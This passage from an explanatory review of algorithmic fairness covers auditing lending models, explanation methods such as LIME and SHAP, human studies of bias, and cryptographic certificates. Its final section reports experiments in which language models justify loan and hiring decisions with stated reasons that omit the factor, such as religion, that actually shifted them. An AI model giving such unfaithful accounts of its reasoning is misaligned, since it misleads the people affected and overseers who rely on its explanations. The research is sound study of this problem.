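Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example in which, at some admission rates, ranking everyone by true value admits a smaller share of D than a rule based on one feature does. So a company that replaces a simple model with a complex one to increase profits may well make the disadvantaged group worse off. The theorem guarantees only that some more complex rule would be better for that group, and somebody would have to look for it.

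The disadvantage condition is also demanding. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average in group D is not enough. In their counterexample, A applicants have a higher average value overall, but D applicants have a higher average both among people with a certain feature and among people without it (Simpson's paradox). A simple rule based on that feature and on group membership then ranks D applicants above comparable A applicants, and no other rule beats it on both figures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open how far the condition can be weakened.

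This kind of simplification is only one route to interpretability, and the theorems don't cover linear models, which add up weighted features, as the lender's points table does. A linear model can give as many different scores as a complex one, so it need not group people together, and its scores need not equal the average true value of the people who receive them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say it is an open question whether their results extend to such models.

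### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a well-built interpretable model often predicts about as well as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Many models usually fit such data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

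Her argument is compatible with the theorems, which prove that a better rule exists but not how much better it is. If a simple model loses almost no accuracy, the incentive to add group membership may be negligible. But two equally accurate models aren't necessarily equally fair, since they can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) partly supports Rudin. It compares several ways of predicting from credit records whether people would repay a credit card. The best complex model used boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees. Given a random person who repaid and a random person who defaulted, this model gives the higher score to the one who repaid about 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary linear model. But the linear model used all 518 variables in the data, and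 few people could follow a points table with 518 rows. A linear model with only five variables was noticeably worse. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.110, compared with 0.096 for the full linear model and 0.093 for the boosted trees. A better simple model may be possible, so these figures don't refute Rudin.

### Regulating a model through a partial description

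Blattner and colleagues mainly studied how a regulator should handle a model too complex to understand in full. In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions possible. The regulator also wants accuracy, but subtracts a penalty for the difference between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. She can either allow only simple models, which she can check completely, or allow any model and set limits on a simplified description of it, which Blattner and colleagues call an explainer.

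The description is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables, in effect the short points table that comes closest to reproducing the model. The regulator sets the table's weights, and the lender controls whatever the table doesn't capture. Blattner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company that oversees a hiring manager's screening algorithm. If the description covers only whether applicants have a college degree, the company controls how much a degree counts. The algorithm can still penalise gaps in a CV, and if those gaps are more common among women, the scores will disadvantage women.

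Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better by allowing complex models if her disagreement with the lender is easier to describe with a few variables than her own ideal model is. For example, a regulator might need hundreds of variables to predict repayment well, but only a handful to capture most of the difference between groups. They also prove that the best description of the model is the one that covers this disagreement. If she is worried about racial disparities, she should choose the variables that best predict race, even if other variables explain more of the model's overall behavior.

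They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted whether each person would avoid default for up to 24 months, and a simulated lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. The models did not use race or ethnicity. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses in order to measure disparities. They used a fifth of the files, which they had kept out of training, to obtain these results:

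| Lender's model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Gap in average predicted repayment, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, with a general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.102 |
| Complex, with an explainer aimed at disparities | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Five-variable, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Five-variable, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

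The general explainer used variables that summarised the risk of default, such as the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The explainer aimed at disparities included the average credit limit on a person's cards, which was more closely related to minority status. With either explainer, the complex model was still more accurate than both five-variable models, and the one aimed at disparities almost eliminated the approval gap.

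Blattner and colleagues find that a simple model reduces the approval gap from 4.5 percentage points to 1.8 if the lender chooses the model, and to 1.0 if the regulator does. Simple models therefore reduced the disparity considerably, though with a greater loss of accuracy. In the introduction, they write that a very simple model reduces the disparity by only 1.0 percentage point, but 1.0 seems to be the gap that remains.

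The near-zero approval gap also depends on the pass mark. The two groups' average predicted repayment still differed by four percentage points, so a different pass mark could produce a larger gap. The regulator's simple model did slightly better on this broader measure than the complex model with the targeted explainer. The theory also assumes that the lender aims only for accuracy. A lender that wanted to exclude a minority would have a reason to exploit whatever the description missed.

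Still, the result suggests that a regulator can make a model fairer without fully understanding it. She needs a description of the part of the model relevant to her concern and data on who belongs to which group.

### How many test cases an audit needs

A regulator who only wants to measure an approval gap may not need a description of the model. She can send applications to the closed model and count the approvals. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied how many such queries she needs to estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within ε.

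The obvious way to measure the gap is to draw random applicants from each group. Measuring it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, so halving the error takes four times as many. By the usual sampling formula, measuring the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 770 applicants from each group, and measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 19,200.

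These figures do not depend on the model's complexity. An auditor needs no more queries for a neural network with a billion parameters than for a points table, because the auditor is estimating two approval rates, not learning how the model works. This is probably the clearest mathematical reason to think that people can detect some kinds of bias in a system without seeing how it works.

An auditor who knows the type of model can sometimes use fewer queries. Suppose the model is linear with d inputs, and the inputs in each group follow a multivariate bell curve. The auditor can vary one input at a time to find the point where the decision flips. She can use these points to work out the relative weights of the inputs, and then use the weights to work out the approval rates. Yan and Zhang prove that the best possible method needs roughly d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, where ε is the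 target error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 inputs and a target error of one percentage point, that is roughly 20 queries instead of 10,000. For sufficiently complex families of models, though, they prove that in the worst case no method does much better than random sampling.

These counts assume that the auditor has realistic applications from each group, which may be harder to obtain than access to the model. They also apply only to the model the auditor queried, and a company could later switch to a different model that gives the same outputs on those queries. Yan and Zhang describe a case in which a small, fixed number of random queries gives a good estimate of the current model's gap, but a guarantee covering every such replacement requires querying about half of all types of applicant. Repeating the audit periodically would probably take less work.

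Later work has refined these bounds. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) derives separate limits for audits with and without protection against later changes to the model, and attributes the gap between them to that protection. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies audits that look for unfairness across many groups, and proves that the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the class of comparisons the auditor uses, even if the company is honest. Searching for a disadvantaged group that nobody has named is therefore harder than measuring one gap between two known groups.

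### When explanations save queries

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, asked how much an auditor gains if the company returns an explanation with each decision. Their test, which differs from Yan and Zhang's, is whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature would sometimes change the decision.

Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If one pair in 100 would get different decisions, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. She needs more if such pairs are rarer.

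An auditor can need only one query if the answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 3 and years at the current address a weight of 4, in suitable units. The smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval alters both, in the proportion 3 to 4. If the model gave no weight to years at the address, the smallest change would alter only income. One counterfactual therefore shows the auditor every feature that a linear model uses. Learning the model from decisions alone, to within an error of ε, would take on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features.

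This works only if the explanation is the nearest point. A lender that tells an applicant she needed £2,000 more in income may have chosen the change easiest for her to make, in which case an auditor couldn't tell from the explanation whether her address also counted.

Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor describes a region around an applicant in which everyone gets the same decision. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone, although in an experiment on income data typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For a decision tree, the explanation can be the path of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case the auditor may have to explore the whole tree, but the average number of queries was much lower. In one tree trained on credit data, with 1,030 nodes, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries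 to find out that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 by random testing.

These savings apply to a narrower question than whether the model is fair. The lender that rejects six postcodes would pass a test for sensitivity to race. An auditor could test for sensitivity to postcode instead, but she would have to suspect postcode first. Explanations seem to help more with tracing a disparity to an input than with detecting the disparity.

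The results also assume that the company answers truthfully. If it answers from a different model, the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be, the auditor can check the explanations with further queries. For anchors, this can take more queries than an audit without explanations. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the auditor should not use anchors when the company is likely to lie.

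### Proofs of fairness for secret models

Cryptography can be used to check a model without seeing it or relying on the company's word. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A friend wants to convince her that they are different colours without saying which is which. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her friend whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

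A company with a lending model first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but the company can't later pass off different ones as the originals. The company then produces a proof, which anyone with the right software can check, that the committed model meets a stated fairness condition. This lets a regulator verify a property of the model while the model stays secret.

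Researchers have built several systems of this kind. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents one for fully connected neural networks, a basic type in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Such proofs have been slow because proving each of a model's predictions separately takes a great deal of computation. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by bounding unfairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular dataset. It produced a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, which is large for a credit model but small beside current language models. *Certified but Private* (August 2026) continues the effort to make proofs about neural networks scale.

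Some systems let a company prove how it made its model, which could help trace bias to its cause. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two of them. Confidential-PROFITT lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the training data confidential. With ZkAudit, a company commits to its training data and model and proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and model. For example, an auditor might ask how often recruiters had rejected women in the training records, and get a verified answer without seeing any individual's record.

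A certificate guarantees only what the company proved. In the system described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the company commits to a model and a dataset, adjusts the model to satisfy a fairness measure on that dataset, and proves that it did so correctly. If the people in the dataset don't resemble later applicants, the model may treat those applicants unequally despite a valid proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) examines this kind of gap between the assumptions behind certificates and their use, and warns that a model can pass a fairness check on the audit data without being fair in practice.

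Someone also has to choose the fairness measure. Certifying that a system has equal approval rates across groups does not guarantee anything about its error rates, or show that the disparities the measure permits are adequately justified.

A rejected applicant may learn from a certificate that the model approves men and women at similar rates, but not which of her details counted against her or whether they were correct. A company whose model fails the test can also withhold the result. Unless a regulator requires certificates, outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that never ran the test.

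## Experiments on whether explanations reveal bias

The mathematical results on explanations assume that each explanation is accurate and has a convenient form. In practice, developers and auditors use software that approximates a model's behaviour, and somebody must interpret the output. Researchers have tested both steps. Some run the software on a model whose bias they have already measured and check whether the explanation reveals it. Others show explanations to people and record whether those people notice the bias or make fairer decisions.

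In both designs, researchers must know about the bias beforehand, so they usually plant it in the data or choose data already well known for it. Someone investigating a deployed system doesn't know in advance what bias is there, and may not know which group it would affect. A method that passes these tests could therefore still miss bias in a deployed system.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Many post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) names LIME and SHAP among the best-known methods. Both require only submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs, so an analyst can use them on a black box.

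LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar cases. Suppose a neural network refuses a loan to a woman who earns £25,000 and has missed two payments. LIME makes many copies of her application with slightly different incomes and payment records, and runs each through the network to get a score. It then fits a linear model to those scores, usually using only a few inputs and giving more weight to the copies most like the original. If the linear model subtracts 12 points for each missed payment and adds one for each extra £1,000 of income, those numbers are the explanation. They apply only to applications similar to hers, and even there they can be inaccurate if the network's scores don't change linearly.

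SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's details one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. These changes can depend on the order in which the details are revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

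For example, suppose a lender approves only people who have a high income and no missed payments. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have no missed payments, and the two are unrelated, so the lender approves a quarter of applicants. If SHAP accounts for an approved applicant's income first, her expected chance of approval rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and her payment record then raises it to 1. Income contributes 0.25 and the payment record 0.5. In the opposite order the two contributions swap, so SHAP assigns each input the average, 0.375. Adding both to the initial 0.25 gives 1.

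In general, for a model with M inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so the software often has to approximate the sum.

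SHAP values add up to the model's output, so they can seem to show discrimination directly. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of two people who both score 0.9 when the average is 0.4. Race contributes 0.3 to the first person's score and income contributes 0.1. For the second person, race contributes 0.1 and income 0.3. Age contributes 0.1 to both scores. Race seems to account for more of the first person's score. Jain and colleagues go further and treat a negligible SHAP value for race as equivalent to demographic parity, or equal rates of favourable outcomes across racial groups.

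They tried their method on the COMPAS reoffending scores. They had no access to the program, so they trained a substitute model on public data that included each defendant's race. Race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05 in the substitute, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. Being white made a low-risk score from the substitute more likely. This suggests that race helps to predict COMPAS scores, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because race in the substitute could stand in for information that COMPAS has and the public data lack.

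### A lender that never sees race

A SHAP value of zero for race doesn't establish parity either. Suppose again that a lender decides only by postcode, and that its application form doesn't ask about race. If 80% of applicants in one racial group live in approved postcodes and 40% of applicants in another do, the impact ratio is 0.5.

SHAP starts from the overall approval rate of 0.6. For anyone the lender refuses, postcode contributes −0.6, while income and every other input contribute nothing. Race gets no attribution because it is not an input. This explanation is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the racial makeup of each postcode would learn nothing about race from it.

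An analyst could add race to the list of inputs, but the result would then depend on how SHAP fills in the details it has not yet revealed. Some versions draw them at random from the whole population, and race still gets zero. Others use values typical of applicants who share the details already revealed. With these versions, learning that an applicant belongs to the second group lowers her expected chance of approval from 0.6 to 0.4. If postcode and race are the only inputs and the lender refuses her, race gets −0.1 and postcode −0.5. This result reflects the disparity, but calculating it requires data on applicants' race, and anyone with those data could simply compare the approval rates.

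Developers can create such a model while trying to prevent discrimination. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) imagine clerks who set interest rates according to salary and race. A model trained on all the data gives weight to race, and an attribution method would show this. If the developer deletes race before training, the model gives weight to postcode instead, although the clerks never considered it. That weight is proportional to the correlation between postcode and race. With a correlation of 0.5, and both variables on the same scale, postcode gets half the weight that race had. A quarter of the original racial gap in interest rates then remains, but the attribution method no longer attributes anything to race.

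Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of the other inputs unchanged, so that none of them becomes a proxy for race. They check each input's influence with SHAP and other measures. Attributions are more useful here than in searching for an unknown bias, because the developer already knows which attribute's influence to remove and has data on that attribute.

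### Finding bias in hate-speech detectors

Text suits attribution methods better, since a comment about a racial or religious group usually contains words that name it. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of experiments on models that detect toxic online comments. They tested whether attributions can identify biased predictions, pick out the fairest of several models, and help reduce bias during training.

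Wang and colleagues tested five models. Two were BERT and RoBERTa, older language models they trained for the task. The other three were Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small chat models they simply asked whether a comment contained hate speech. The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned a race, gender or religion. The researchers left out comments with slurs, because a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic.

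The researchers measured bias in a single prediction by replacing the group words in the comment, for example "black" with "white", and recording how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They call this change individual unfairness. If a model is 70% confident that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but on average 50% confident when the same comment is about Christians or Jews, the individual unfairness is 20 percentage points.

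They then ran 16 variants of attribution methods, including SHAP but not LIME, and measured the model's reliance on a group by the largest attribution to any group word. If a method works, reliance should be high where individual unfairness is high. The results below are for comments about race in one of the datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that reliance tracked unfairness perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not track it at all.

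| Attribution method | How it scores a word | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | Size of the change in output when the word is missing | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | Weight the model gives the word during processing | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | Sensitivity of the output to tiny changes in the word's numerical form | 0.50 | 0.32 |
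| DecompX | Contribution traced through the model's layers | 0.40 | Not tested |
| SHAP | Average contribution over combinations of words | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, averaged | As above, but positive and negative effects can cancel | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some methods can identify biased predictions, especially in BERT, but an auditor who happened to choose SHAP would have learned little. The success of occlusion is less surprising given how similar it is to the measure of unfairness. Occlusion removes a group word, the measure replaces it, and both check how the output changes.

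The auditor also has to know which words to look for. This was a small obstacle for gender. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at pronouns such as "he" and "her", even though they measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. Proxies are a harder problem. Earlier research they cite found that hate-speech detectors are biased against African-American English, and a comment in that dialect may contain no group words. This method would then find no reliance on race, much as SHAP finds none in the postcode lender.

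#### Why more faithful explanations weren't better

One might expect the most faithful explanations, meaning those that best reflect how the model reached its output, to be the best for finding bias. A common test of faithfulness is to mask the words with the highest attributions. If those words mattered, masking them should change the output a lot, and masking all the other words should change it little.

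Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it finds bias. DecompX was the most faithful method for BERT on both tests, yet attention, which was much less faithful, was better at identifying biased predictions. They give two reasons. First, tests of faithfulness cover every word in a comment, whereas finding bias depends only on the attributions to group words. Second, these tests mask words, whereas individual unfairness depends on how the output changes when one group is replaced with another. If mentioning any religion shifted a model's output by the same large amount, masking the word "Muslim" would change the output a great deal, but replacing it with "Christian" would not.

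This also matters beyond hate speech, because a regulator who required companies to give faithful explanations would not necessarily get the ones that best expose discrimination.

#### Choosing a fairer model

Attributions did worse when Wang and colleagues used them to compare models. They tested an ordinary version of each older language model and six versions trained with techniques for reducing bias. They tested each chat model with four sets of instructions, some of which asked it to be fair. They ranked the versions by average reliance on group words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness in other comments.

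No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the group words in the sample and measuring unfairness directly. Direct measurement often took less computation too, and for the chat models it ranked the versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias change how a model processes text, so an attribution of a given size may mean something different in each version.

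The direct measurement requires no knowledge of how the model works, so in this experiment someone who wanted the fairest model did better by treating every candidate as a black box. However, neither approach could predict gaps between groups in accuracy or in false positive and false negative rates. A model whose output barely changes when one group word is swapped for another can still make more mistakes on comments about one group, perhaps because those comments use different language.

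#### Reducing bias during training

A developer can also use attributions to change a model. Training normally penalises wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues added a second penalty for relying on group words:

total penalty = penalty for errors + α × reliance on group words

The number α is the weight the developer gives to reliance. The researchers tried several values and kept those that best balanced accuracy and fairness on comments set aside for this purpose.

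This often worked. In one test with BERT, the share of toxic comments missed initially differed by 8.9 percentage points between comments about black people and comments about white people. That gap fell to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates rose from about one point to more than three, even in the version chosen to minimise it. Across methods and models, the most consistent improvement was in missed toxic comments.

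Dimanov and colleagues had earlier suggested that reducing a model's apparent reliance on a protected attribute could leave it no fairer, or even less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute their different result to their choice of α, since Dimanov's team had chosen theirs for accuracy alone. If they are right, this technique works only if the developer measures fairness separately, rather than relying on the explanations to show when the bias has gone.

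Penalising an explanation may also only make the explanation look better. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for bias again in the models they had trained this way. Occlusion and most methods based on the size of gradients still identified biased predictions. Attention became much less useful, particularly in models trained to reduce attention to group words. An auditor would be wise to use a different method from the one the developer trained against.

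### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation can itself treat groups unequally. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity, the rate at which the simple model inside an explanation gives the same answer as the model it describes. They used data on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they explained both a neural network and a simpler statistical model.

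Average fidelity was above 85%, but there were large differences between groups. When LIME explained the neural network trained on the law students' data, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest score was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For the income data, fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The gaps were much smaller for the simpler model, at about two points in both cases, and almost vanished in the data on reoffending. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

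SHAP had no gap when the explanation included every input, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output. But people usually want a short explanation, and when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the inputs, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

These errors can mislead someone looking for bias if they distort the comparison between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap in approval rates shown by the explanation differs from the model's real gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 60% of women, but its explanation implies that it approves 60% of men and 50% of women. The average error is zero for men and −10 points for women, so the explanation shows a ten-point gap that doesn't exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

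Errors in opposite directions cancel in this calculation, so a large fidelity gap may not distort the comparison much. The difference in average error was only 0.8 points for the income data and 3.8 for the law students. The main harm may therefore be to individuals in the worst-served group, who are more likely to get a wrong explanation of their own case.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. The difference in how accurately the officer judged men and women grew with the fidelity gap. They estimate that this could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. Their figures for how explanations influence people came from a study of a different task, so the estimate mainly shows that the harm is possible.

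These errors are accidental, but as Wang and colleagues note, developers can also deliberately produce explanations that make a biased model look innocent.

### Whether people notice bias in explanations

An explanation that contains evidence of bias is useful only if readers recognise the evidence. Wang and colleagues gave six annotators explanations of 48 predictions about comments on race and asked how far each prediction seemed to rely on bias. The correlation between their answers and the measured unfairness was 0.43 with the best explanation method and −0.08 with the worst. It was only 0.12 with the method that annotators found easiest to interpret. The test was very small, but it suggests that asking users which explanations they find clear is a poor way to choose a method.

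What readers already believe matters too. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, recruited 160 people online and showed each of them six predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the raw COMPAS data, which counted being black as a sign of higher risk, and half saw a model trained on data adjusted to remove most of this effect. In two of the six cases, the defendant was someone for whom a change of race alone would reverse the raw model's prediction. Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7 after reading one of four kinds of explanation:

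- how much weight the model gave each input;
- how often people in each category, such as an age group, had reoffended in the training data;
- which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction;
- what had happened to similar defendants.

People rated the raw model as less fair than the adjusted model, and were more critical of cases where race could reverse the prediction. Explanations of individual decisions exposed these cases better than general descriptions of the model. The most effective explanations stated outright that a different race would have changed the result.

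But this worked only for people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants considered it fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one. The explanations showed them what the model did, but they saw nothing wrong with it. Race was also an explicit input in this experiment, so even the participants who objected to its use never had to recognise a proxy for it.

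### Whether noticing bias leads to fairer decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested proxies directly and also recorded what people decided. They assigned invented genders to borrowers in real data on small loans, so that women appeared to repay late more often. One model used gender as an input, while another used the applicant's university instead and learned to rate graduates of women's colleges lower.

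The researchers recruited 350 participants online, and each judged ten applicants with help from one of these models. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. Everyone then learned that the model had favoured men, and some of those using the university model also learned which colleges were mainly for women. All the participants then judged ten more applicants.

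| Comparison | Model that used gender | Model that used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no explanations, before any disclosure | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions became less fair | No change in noticing, and decisions became less fair |
| After disclosure of the bias, without explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
| After disclosure of the bias and the link between university and gender, without explanations | Did not apply | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions were no fairer |
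| After disclosure of the bias, with explanations | No significant change in noticing or in the ratio, though people accepted more women | More people noticed unfairness, and decisions became fairer |
| Explanations and disclosure against neither | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions were no fairer | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions were no fairer |

"Fairer" here means that participants accepted women and men at more similar rates. Explanations made people accept fewer women whichever model they worked with, even though those who saw gender in the chart were more likely to call the model unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Participants' comments support this. People who saw no explanations relied on their own opinions of a college, while some who saw them concluded that an applicant from a women's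 college "didn't go to a good college".

Disclosure with explanations improved decisions about graduates of women's colleges, but mostly by undoing the damage from the explanations, since people who had both were no fairer than people who had neither. No group judged the second ten applicants without disclosure, so practice might also account for some of the change. Participants still made fairer decisions than the model would have alone, whatever information they received.

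Other experiments point to similar problems. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, whose work Goyal and colleagues summarise, found that people thought a system less fair when explanations highlighted protected attributes. The less fair they thought it, the more often they overrode its predictions, even when doing so made the results less fair. Suspicion of a model evidently doesn't help people identify which of its predictions to change. Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the researchers removed the model and its explanations.

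These findings fit a wider pattern in research on how people use AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews many experiments and reports that explanations have often failed to help people tell when to rely on a system, and have sometimes made them worse at it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which people relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Neither paper studies bias against groups, but both are relevant because biased predictions are often wrong.

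Most participants in the experiments on bias were members of the public who judged a few invented or historical cases, with no consequences for anyone. A loan officer who handles thousands of applications might learn which colleges are for women, or stop reading the explanations. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Explanations that state the bias directly

If people struggle to infer bias from a list of inputs, an explanation could state how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) by asking 48 people to decide whether to grant parole. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how far the system favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed most.

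Daish and colleagues compared how accurately each person judged black and white prisoners. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly, although the charts were only about ethnicity. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer.

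The different numbers of decisions make this conclusion doubtful. Someone who judges only four prisoners from each group will often do better on one group by luck, and luck matters less with 16 from each. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout, the expected gap is about 27 percentage points with four prisoners from each group, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. The reported gaps fall by about as much. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the whole improvement.

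The researchers also generated the charts at random instead of from a real model, and balanced the recommendations so that they gave no useful information about who would reoffend. This let them control exactly what people saw, but understanding the charts couldn't have helped anyone make better decisions. A more convincing test would use a real biased model and have people make the same number of decisions with and without the chart.

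## Experiments on language models: outputs, stated reasons and internal states

Many large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can read it without special software. If that reasoning were complete, bias would be easy to find. A lender, for example, could search the reasoning for mentions of race. Researchers can also compare a model's answers for different people and, if they have its parameters, examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In experiments since 2023, these three sources of evidence have often conflicted.

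### Reasons that leave out the bias

Doubts about stated reasons go back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested language models on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports that the models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotypical feature that influenced them. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful.

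Tests of this kind usually require someone to choose the stereotypes in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for what they call unverbalized biases. A concept such as religion counts as one if changing it systematically shifts a model's decisions and the model rarely cites it as a reason in the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and leave others to judge whether a factor is legitimate.

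The procedure starts with a set of inputs, such as loan applications. A language model is given 30 of them, without the tested model's answers, and lists concepts that might affect decisions. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of each application, one that makes the concept prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The tested model decides on both versions, and another model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cites the concept as a ground for the decision. Reasoning that dismisses the concept as "not a factor" also counts as citing it.

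Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to separate real effects from chance. The test considers only the pairs where the two decisions differ. Suppose a model gives both versions the same answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. If the concept made no difference, the other 100 pairs should split about evenly between the two directions. A split of 55 to 45 could easily occur by chance, but one as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Testing many concepts makes false alarms more likely, so the researchers divide the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of concepts. They also drop any concept that the model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the pairs where the decision changed.

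In one example, two versions of a loan application differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, saying that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision differed between versions.

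The reported significance level implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. The effect is therefore clear only across all the pairs, and no single changed decision proves that religion was the cause. An applicant who saw only his own refusal and a plausible explanation citing his debts could not have discovered the effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every gender bias they found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group, by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. They also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for. For example, Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English. The procedure can't determine whether this effect is harmless, as a lender might say,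 or whether fluency is acting as a proxy for national origin.

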